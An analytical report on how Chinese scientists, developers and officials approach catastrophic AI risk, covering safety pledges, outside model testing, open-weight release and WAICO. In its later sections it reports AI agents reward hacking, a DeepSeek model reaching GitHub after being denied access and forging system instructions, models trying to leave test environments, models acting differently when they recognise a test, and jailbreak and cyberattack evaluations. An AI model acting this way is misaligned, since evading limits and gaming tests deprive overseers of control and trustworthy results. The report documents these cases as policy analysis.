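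Still, three heads of leading Western developers signed a warning about extinction from AI, and the documented remarks of their Chinese counterparts include nothing similar. Political caution could explain part of the gap. A belief that they are behind could also contribute, since they may assume that another developer will build the first dangerous system. At the January summit, Lin estimated that the US had ten to a hundred times China's computing power, and Tang thought the American lead might be widening.

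### Scientists and policy figures

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. At WAIC in 2024 he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later, in a newspaper report that MIRI cites, he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), in July 2026 he named three main risks from the most advanced AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably meaning a decline in people's ability to think for themselves.

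Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In 2024 he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

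Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, wrote with Yao and many foreign scientists in *Science* in 2024 about a possible "irreversible loss of human control". Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua scientist and former president of the technology company Baidu, was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report. His advisory role shows that he takes the subject seriously, but not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

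Zheng Nanning's warning matters because he had briefed the Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025. Wen Gao had briefed the first. Three months later, in a speech at WAIC, Zheng said that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that he had not spoken publicly on the subject before. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

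Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security institute at Tsinghua, shares the concern about catastrophe but disagrees with some Western scientists about open models. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has warned that releasing the weights of ever more powerful models could lead to disaster. In a February 2025 article, Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Her position also suits China, whose leading developers release open models.

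The heads of two state-backed laboratories worry about advanced AI but don't want to stop it. One of them, Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that would surpass humans, and admitted that he didn't know whether "angels or devils" would result. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By mid-2025 he said it was better to speed up defences than to slow the technology. But Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that BAAI has not produced much safety research.

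Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab has put more resources behind his views. He argues for a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve as fast as capability, making a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other. His lab does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram is less impressed by the lab's model SafeWork-R1, which Zhou presents as safe by design, because its training doesn't obviously differ from the usual methods.

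Of these figures, Zhang Bo, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, is the closest to a sceptic. In 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but worried about fraud using faked video. He also said that humans had "already lost control" of neural networks while the networks were still rudimentary, by which he meant that they were unreliable and hard to explain. At the January 2026 summit he said that people fear machine consciousness most, but told company leaders that they might not need to think that far ahead. He questioned whether machines should align with humans at all, arguing that humans are greedy and deceptive. In his view, the people who build and use AI need governing more than the machines do.

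Many of the remarks that Logogram collected from Huang, Zhou and Zhang were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and the speakers made no effort to publicise them abroad. Most of the remarks are therefore unlikely to be attempts to reassure foreigners, which foreign readers sometimes suspect when Chinese experts talk about AI risk. Chinese experts avoid contradicting settled Party policy, and some may want to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. But they have considerable freedom on questions that the Party has left open, and people who have raised the same worry for years, as Huang has, probably mean it.

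### What the scientists have asked for together

Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, with Yao as one of the main conveners. After a meeting in Britain in October 2023, they declared that the world needed coordinated action on safety research and governance to keep uncontrolled AI development from posing unacceptable risks.

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, produced a statement called the Shanghai Consensus. Its signatories asked developers of the most advanced AI to give assurances that their systems are safe. They also called for global red lines for AI behaviour, with verifiable compliance, and for investment in systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, but in Shanghai the signatories said that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine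 their creators' controls.

Yao, Xue, Fu, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and researchers from Shanghai AI Lab signed the warning. Foreign signatories included Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, also signed, which shows that a Chinese company founder can publicly endorse such a warning. The demand for verification matters for international oversight because somebody would have to do the checking. But the signatories acted as individuals and did not commit their governments or Zhu's company.

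### CnAISDA

The same circle of experts built CnAISDA. When Britain and the US announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, trace the public discussion to a BAAI conference in June 2024, where Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes and websites, each apparently hoping to become the official one. CnAISDA appeared in Paris in February 2025 as a network, so the government did not have to choose between them.

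CnAISDA's eight founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), an institute under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues were surprised by CCID's inclusion because it had done little on AI. They suggest it might handle coordination or represent industry among members that care more about safety. Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university.

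CnAISDA doesn't appear to test models itself, although several of its members do. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. Its main job is to talk to foreigners, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". In July 2026 it brought together more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants in Shanghai for a closed discussion of how to evaluate advanced AI and recognise each other's standards.

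The state supports CnAISDA, but outsiders don't know how close the relationship is. Fu said at the start that it had government support. Huo Fupeng, an official of the economic planning agency, confirmed this at WAIC in July 2025, which Concordia AI counts as the first public confirmation by an official. A year later the organisers described the network as "representing China". A foreign government still can't tell from these statements whether CnAISDA can make a promise on China's behalf. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, while the experts who lead it appear genuinely concerned about catastrophe.

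CnAISDA presents itself differently to English and Chinese readers. In its English name, "safety" comes before "development", but the Chinese name reverses the order. The English version of its launch document proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes early warning without mentioning thresholds. The omission could be a translator's choice, but a threshold would require someone to say in advance how much danger is too much. Both versions say the world should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which is a strong position for a government-backed network.

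### The public, and why optimists can also be afraid

The Chinese public is unusually positive about AI. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the US. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese samples tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, so the true figure may be lower, but sampling probably doesn't explain all of the 44-point gap.

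But the question was about products and services, not whether future AI might escape human control or help someone build a weapon, and most people presumably answered with translation apps and chatbots in mind. A respondent could expect AI to improve daily life and still think there is a small chance of disaster, so the poll can't show that the Chinese public is unafraid of catastrophe.

Chen told the Wuzhen conference that he was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about what it could do to society. Huang signed a call for a pause, yet he hopes that AGI will become the guardian of human civilisation and carry it into space. High hopes for AI can make the danger seem greater, because hope and fear both rest on the belief that the technology will become very powerful.

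### From scientists to laboratories

The scientists have good access to China's leaders. Zheng briefed the Politburo, and Xue advises the State Council and chaired the body that published China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which call for AI to remain under human control. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. Singer and colleagues see signs in Xi's April 2025 remarks that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing him. Xi made those remarks two months after CnAISDA's launch, but he could have taken the same ideas from his own officials or from foreign debates.

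Access to Xi doesn't give the scientists a say in what DeepSeek or Moonshot trains. Yang Zhilin holds 51.8 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company, according to WireScreen, and Liang has even more control over DeepSeek. Yao's teaching gives him a more indirect form of influence. His undergraduate programme at Tsinghua sends graduates to some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions, so some of their engineers have studied under Yao, who warns of extinction. They don't necessarily share his fears. Tang, for example, has spent about twenty years at Tsinghua, and his speech at the January summit was about how to make machines more capable.

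Zhou is the clearest case of a safety advocate who runs a laboratory that trains advanced models. Paul Triolo, who also contributed to the Asia Society collection, left WAIC in 2026 convinced that Chinese thinking on safety had matured greatly in a year, and Shanghai AI Lab was his main example. His view is compatible with Graylin's more pessimistic account because Triolo drew mostly on research institutes, while Graylin was describing developers. Triolo also found little public evidence that Zhou's laboratory can legally demand access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect what regulators approve.

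If Chinese developers treat safety as compliance, the scientists can best influence them through regulators. Requiring laboratories to test their models for deception or escape would probably change their work more than another warning from Yao.

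## What have Chinese AI companies promised, and what do they do?

Chinese AI companies have signed safety pledges that closely resemble those of their American competitors, but they publish much less information that outsiders could use to check whether they keep those pledges. In the second half of 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot also began to withhold some model capabilities that could help hackers, which is stronger evidence of concern than signing a pledge.

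### The pledges

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a written policy that ties dangerous capability levels to required safeguards, before the next summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, and MiniMax joined in early 2025. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told the summit that safety might not be the most urgent problem but was extremely important and needed early preparation, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*.

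Neither company seems to have kept the central promise. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 2026, still found no published framework at Z.ai. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. Three of the 12 are from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, so the practice is not limited to American companies. Mistral, a French company that also signed in Seoul, had no full framework either.

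According to the Future of Life Institute, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a red line, in some cases because competitors might not pause. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a framework for such limits.

In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT, released a Chinese version of the pledge, signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. They promised to set up dedicated safety teams, red-team their models (have testers attack them to find weaknesses) and strengthen data security. The text closely follows the Seoul commitments, and Singer saw it as a sign of a surprising consensus on safeguards between leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees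 AI Safety* (2025) quotes him and responds that the Party's own goals for AI limit what individual companies can do. The similar wording shows that Chinese companies know what their Western counterparts have promised, but not that they would act on those promises if the government wanted something else.

The seventeen companies' promises are hard to check because a company can have a safety team and attack its own models to test them without telling anyone. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found some signs of this work. Alibaba's Qwen model team and its company-wide security team were both working on safety, and Z.ai had some procedures for responding to incidents.

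In July 2025 companies renewed the pledge at WAIC, this time under CnAISDA. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek was absent, but it also skipped most of the major technology conferences that year, so its absence is only weak evidence that it was less willing to make promises. AI Frontiers suggested that the real test would be whether the signatories complied. More than a year later, the best way to judge compliance is by what they publish.

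### What the companies publish about their models

Concordia AI's 2025 report covered 13 leading Chinese developers, according to ZDNet Korea. Nine had published technical reports, but only three had published specific safety results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse or on loss of control. In Concordia's 2026 count, five of ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results with at least one release in the past year. The share roughly doubled, but the two groups of companies differ, and a developer needed to publish results for only one model to count in 2026.

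The record looks much worse when counted by model. SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Results for just nine models were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis's standard was not especially demanding, since it counted tests for ordinary problems such as toxic language and privacy as well as tests for dangerous capabilities.

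Still, the 3.6 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem. The count goes back to 2021 and averages 95 models per company, so it must include many old or minor releases that nobody would expect to be dangerous. Some companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US companies, which publish safety reports for only some of their major launches.

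More importantly for catastrophic risk, the same review found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety reports for some of their frontier models. The institute's reviewers gave those three companies a C+ for assessing risk and gave all three Chinese companies they graded an F.

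### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The July 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to protection for whistleblowers. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a questionnaire. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return it. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi from Beijing and Stuart Russell from Berkeley, then graded each company against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades into a score out of 4.3.

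| Company | Home | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
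| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three leading US companies scored well above everyone else, but nationality explains less of the difference among the remaining companies. xAI, Elon Musk's company, scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral came last despite being based in the EU, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. Even the leaders did badly on existential safety, the domain that covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

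The reviewers thought Z.ai and Alibaba owed their grades largely to Chinese regulation. They described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" about highly advanced AI. They also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with being more open than other Chinese companies.

The index is biased towards companies that publish in the ways Western institutions expect. It gives credit for reporting to a G7 process, signing an EU code of practice and answering the institute's own questionnaire, all of which Chinese companies have less reason to do. But these items belong to only one of the six domains, and the Chinese companies' worst grades are in others. The index is a good measure of what outsiders can verify, but a weaker one of how dangerous a company's models are, because judging that requires testing them.

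### A Chinese framework and a Chinese monitor

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory rather than a company, wrote a detailed frontier safety framework. It published the framework with Concordia AI during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models.

The framework has four steps. First, the developer identifies severe risks. The published tests cover seven: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Second, the developer sets a "yellow line" for each risk, which gives early warning, and a "red line", which marks an intolerable danger. Third, it tests the model and places it in a green, yellow or red zone. Fourth, it responds according to the zone. A model in the green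 zone can go into routine use with continued monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer must suspend its development, deployment or both.

In the 2025 tests, every model was in a green or yellow zone, and none had crossed a red line. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's choice of risks and methods had moved closer to British and American practice. The lab also used test software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body.

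This framework is the closest Chinese equivalent to those Anthropic and OpenAI publish, and its rule on suspension is strict. But the companies with the most widely used Chinese models don't have to follow it. American frameworks are at least written by the companies that decide whether to release the models.

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which runs the same tests on models from different companies and repeats them as new models appear. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each domain, Concordia measures what a model can do and how safely it behaves, and combines the two into a Risk Index. A capable model can therefore get a low risk score if its safeguards are good. The platform's first report, summarised in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covered models from 15 developers. The GPT and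 Claude families had consistently low risk scores in all four domains, although they were among the most capable models. Cyber risk scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then declined.

That report, from late 2025, also found that the highest score in each domain had risen over the previous year, by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

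The August results are the most alarming so far, but Concordia had launched a second version of the platform in July, so new tests or a new scoring method may account for part of the rise. The index is also a relative measure, so a tripled score does not mean that a catastrophe has become three times as likely.

### What outside testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published the most detailed foreign tests of Chinese models. It works for a government that competes with China, and politics can affect what it releases. In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its launch, but the results went unpublished for months.

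In September 2025 CAISI gave DeepSeek and US models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. This test of ordinary misuse shows that a criminal could easily get DeepSeek to cooperate, but not that the answers would have enabled a disaster.

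A newer Chinese model did much better on a similar test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 clearly malicious hacking requests and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It also resisted every publicly known attempt to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents.

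These safeguards had a large gap. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a criminal purpose, and the model never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so we can't infer from it how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon.

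CAISI tested the US models' safeguards with the extra filters that their developers run around them, but it ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI servers with only the safeguards built into the model, so the two tests were not quite comparable. The GLM-5.2 test was realistic for an open-weight model, because an attacker can run it the same way. The results are less informative about the use of GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service.

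Other tests measure how much damage a model could do. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the American developers' extra filters for this test because it wanted to measure ability.

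CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

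UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The test used a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it doesn't show that Kimi K3 could bring down a power grid. But it measures something much closer to catastrophic capability than a count of refused requests does. Neither the GLM-5.2 nor the Kimi K3 assessment tested for loss of control.

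Chinese testers have found weak safeguards too. CAICT evaluated 15 coding models in 2025 and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced prompts, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. These tests again covered ordinary misuse, though CAICT warned that coding models could make large automated cyberattacks possible. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models and offered certificates, according to ChinAI, so a company that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to take part.

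All such results may be too favourable, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Chinese models do this, but the highest rate in that study, nearly 80 percent, was for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

### What changed in 2026

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because people might use the model for cyberattacks. Moonshot had been planning to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launch. A company loses users and publicity when it delays a release, so Z.ai's decision is better evidence of concern than its signature in Seoul. Frontier safety frameworks are supposed to lead to decisions like this, although Z.ai had not published one by June.

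Z.ai had reason to be careful, because its GLM-5.3 model was close to American models at cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August the company opened a website listing security flaws that its models had found. It claimed to have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, which runs much of the internet. Z.ai later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Chinese rules control how companies disclose such flaws, so a developer that wants to be open about them may not be able to.

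In October Concordia AI reported that Kimi had curbed its help with cyber offence, three months after the British and American testers found that nothing stopped it from giving such help. The change is a real improvement for people who use Kimi through Moonshot, but it would do little about copies of Kimi K3 that other people run themselves. ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia reported the same month, may have more power over what users can do, since ByteDance keeps some of its models closed and can change them after launch. The department is only a start, and its value depends on whether it can delay a product.

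Despite its failing grade, DeepSeek is the most forthcoming Chinese laboratory on reward hacking, according to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for high scores, and reward hacking occurs when an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task. OpenAI named it as a main reason for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. DeepSeek disclosed that one of its models had reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after being denied access by other routes. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. Concordia AI has described DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking.

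Other Chinese developers have admitted to parts of the same problem. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems early in training because more capable agents explore more aggressively. Z.ai and Xiaomi reported agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test. Alibaba tested its Qwen3.8 alongside rival models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 was the likeliest of them to try to leave its test environment, and Qwen3.8 sometimes tried too. MiniMax has written about reward hacking in mathematics and chatbots, but not about whether its agents try to escape.

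These papers are important evidence because the developers' own engineers wrote them and they describe early forms of loss of control. The engineers seem to treat loss of control as a practical problem, since an agent that cheats is a worse product and one that crashes the servers is expensive. They may be working on the right problem without thinking of it as a catastrophic risk.

No Chinese company has disclosed that an agent broke out of a properly secured test environment or attacked an outside organisation, though OpenAI and Anthropic both have. There may have been no such incidents in China, since Chinese models are generally less capable. But an incident could also have gone unpublicised, because China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. The US has no general federal requirement to disclose them publicly either, and the public first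 learned of the OpenAI attack from its victim, Hugging Face. Colville argues that a Chinese victim would be less likely to disclose an attack.

### The argument over open weights

Z.ai says releasing its models helps people who defend computer systems. A hospital or a small software company can use an open model to find weaknesses in its own systems without asking an American company for access. Companies also have commercial reasons to release models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that a free model brings publicity to a little-known laboratory. Technicians at Moonshot told its author that their researchers preferred open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

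Open release also has defenders in the US. When American officials considered restrictions on Chinese models in 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare. Some signatories have a direct interest in open models, including Nvidia, for example, which sells the chips that people use to run them.

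The argument against releasing models openly is that a release can't be undone and that, as CAISI also points out, users can get around the safeguards. *Red Lines* treats the spread of capable Chinese open models as a serious and growing threat to US national security. There is already some evidence of misuse. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

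An open model such as Kimi K3 could be a better tool for an attack than the best American models, even if it is six months behind them. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its developer's filters and may lose the account. The danger added by releasing an open model therefore depends on how it compares with what the same criminal could get a closed one to do.

Timing is therefore central to the dispute. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models when CAISI (2026) tested it in April. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models was shrinking, and that defenders had a "short window" before today's best abilities could become available without the same safeguards. The gap was larger on some broader tasks than on narrow cyber tests. Open release will do less harm if defenders use the delay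 to find and repair flaws. A staged release like that of GLM-5.3 gives them more time, so it is a sensible compromise for cyberattacks. It would help less against biological weapons, because defenders cannot repair the human body's weaknesses the way they repair software.

Chinese officials have so far accepted the risk of open-weight release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider any of them unacceptably dangerous. It also lists what China gains from such releases, including foreign users who depend on Chinese technology and may think better of the country. But Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that China may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. The curbs that the Commerce Ministry discussed with companies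 in July would limit foreign downloads of weights but still let foreigners use the models online, according to OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*. New export controls on AI followed in the autumn, but Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open-weight release.

### Why the leading US companies do more

Chinese developers may worry less about catastrophe. This fits the attitude to safety that Graylin and colleagues reported from Shanghai, and the years when these companies published no tests for biological weapons or loss of control. It fits less well with Z.ai's delay and DeepSeek's candour. Chinese developers seem to respond to dangers they can see in their own models, but do little about those that are still hypothetical. Anthropic, by contrast, published its first framework in 2023, when its models were far weaker than Kimi K3.

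A shortage of computing power is a popular explanation in China. An article in Lawfare describes meetings with AI researchers there, nearly all of whom complained of it. Thorough testing takes computing power and skilled staff, and Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. But writing a policy costs very little, and companies much smaller than Alibaba have published one. xAI has enormous computing resources and still received an F. A shortage could explain why a Chinese company runs fewer tests, but it is a poor excuse for not disclosing which tests it ran.

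Weaker pressure to publish explains that silence better. The Future of Life Institute observed that US companies expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Chinese companies must send the results of mandatory registration tests to regulators, but no Chinese rule requires them to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks. Customers and journalists also ask fewer questions when companies have no tradition of answering them. If weaker pressure is the main cause, some Chinese companies may be doing more than their grades suggest.

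Pressure probably explains most of the gap in publication, and lower concern probably explains much of the gap in testing. The difference would matter if Beijing required developers to publish tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies that already run them could comply within weeks, but companies that had never taken the risk seriously would have to start from almost nothing.

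## Is the World AI Cooperation Organization an oversight body?

WAICO, which China founded in July 2026, doesn't appear to be an oversight body. According to official descriptions, it will train people, align technical standards and widen access to AI. The descriptions don't mention a power to check what a member or a company does. An international organisation could in principle add a second check on Chinese developers that don't test for the most serious dangers, who now answer for this only to their own government.

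### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a counterweight to Western rule-making that would offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Xi Jinping promoted the plan on 1 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026.

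In June 2026 Chinese officials said they were speeding up preparations for the organization. CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster, presented the project as a response to developing countries' wish for help in closing the digital divide.

Kazakhstan's AI ministry invited public comments until 15 July on its draft decision to sign the founding agreement, and Kazakhstan signed the next day. Kazinform's *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported that the initiative then included up to 50 countries, so some governments apparently followed the talks without signing at the ceremony. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays Reuters, reported that no country had formally announced its membership before the ceremony.

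The organization has 29 founding members, including China, for which Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed on 16 July. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) could be read as implying 30, because it mentions his signature separately from those of "29 countries". Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* gives a full list. The website is best known for cars and would be a weak source on its own, but Reuters counted 12 Asian founders, which matches the list only if China is counted among them.

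Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
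| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These make 37. By 9 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry was counting 38 founding members, but its spokesman did not list them.

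The 37 countries do not include the US, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, all large democracies, are members, but few members other than China develop advanced AI. Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that his country was one of the few with large language models of its own. None of the 12 companies that METR lists as having a frontier safety policy comes from any of the 37 countries. If WAICO did inspect frontier developers, it would mostly inspect Chinese ones.

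### What is known about the agreement

The Foreign Ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry doesn't mention WAICO's governing organs, how members vote, who funds it, how a country joins or leaves, or how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect, so it is hard to tell from this description how much power the organisation has.

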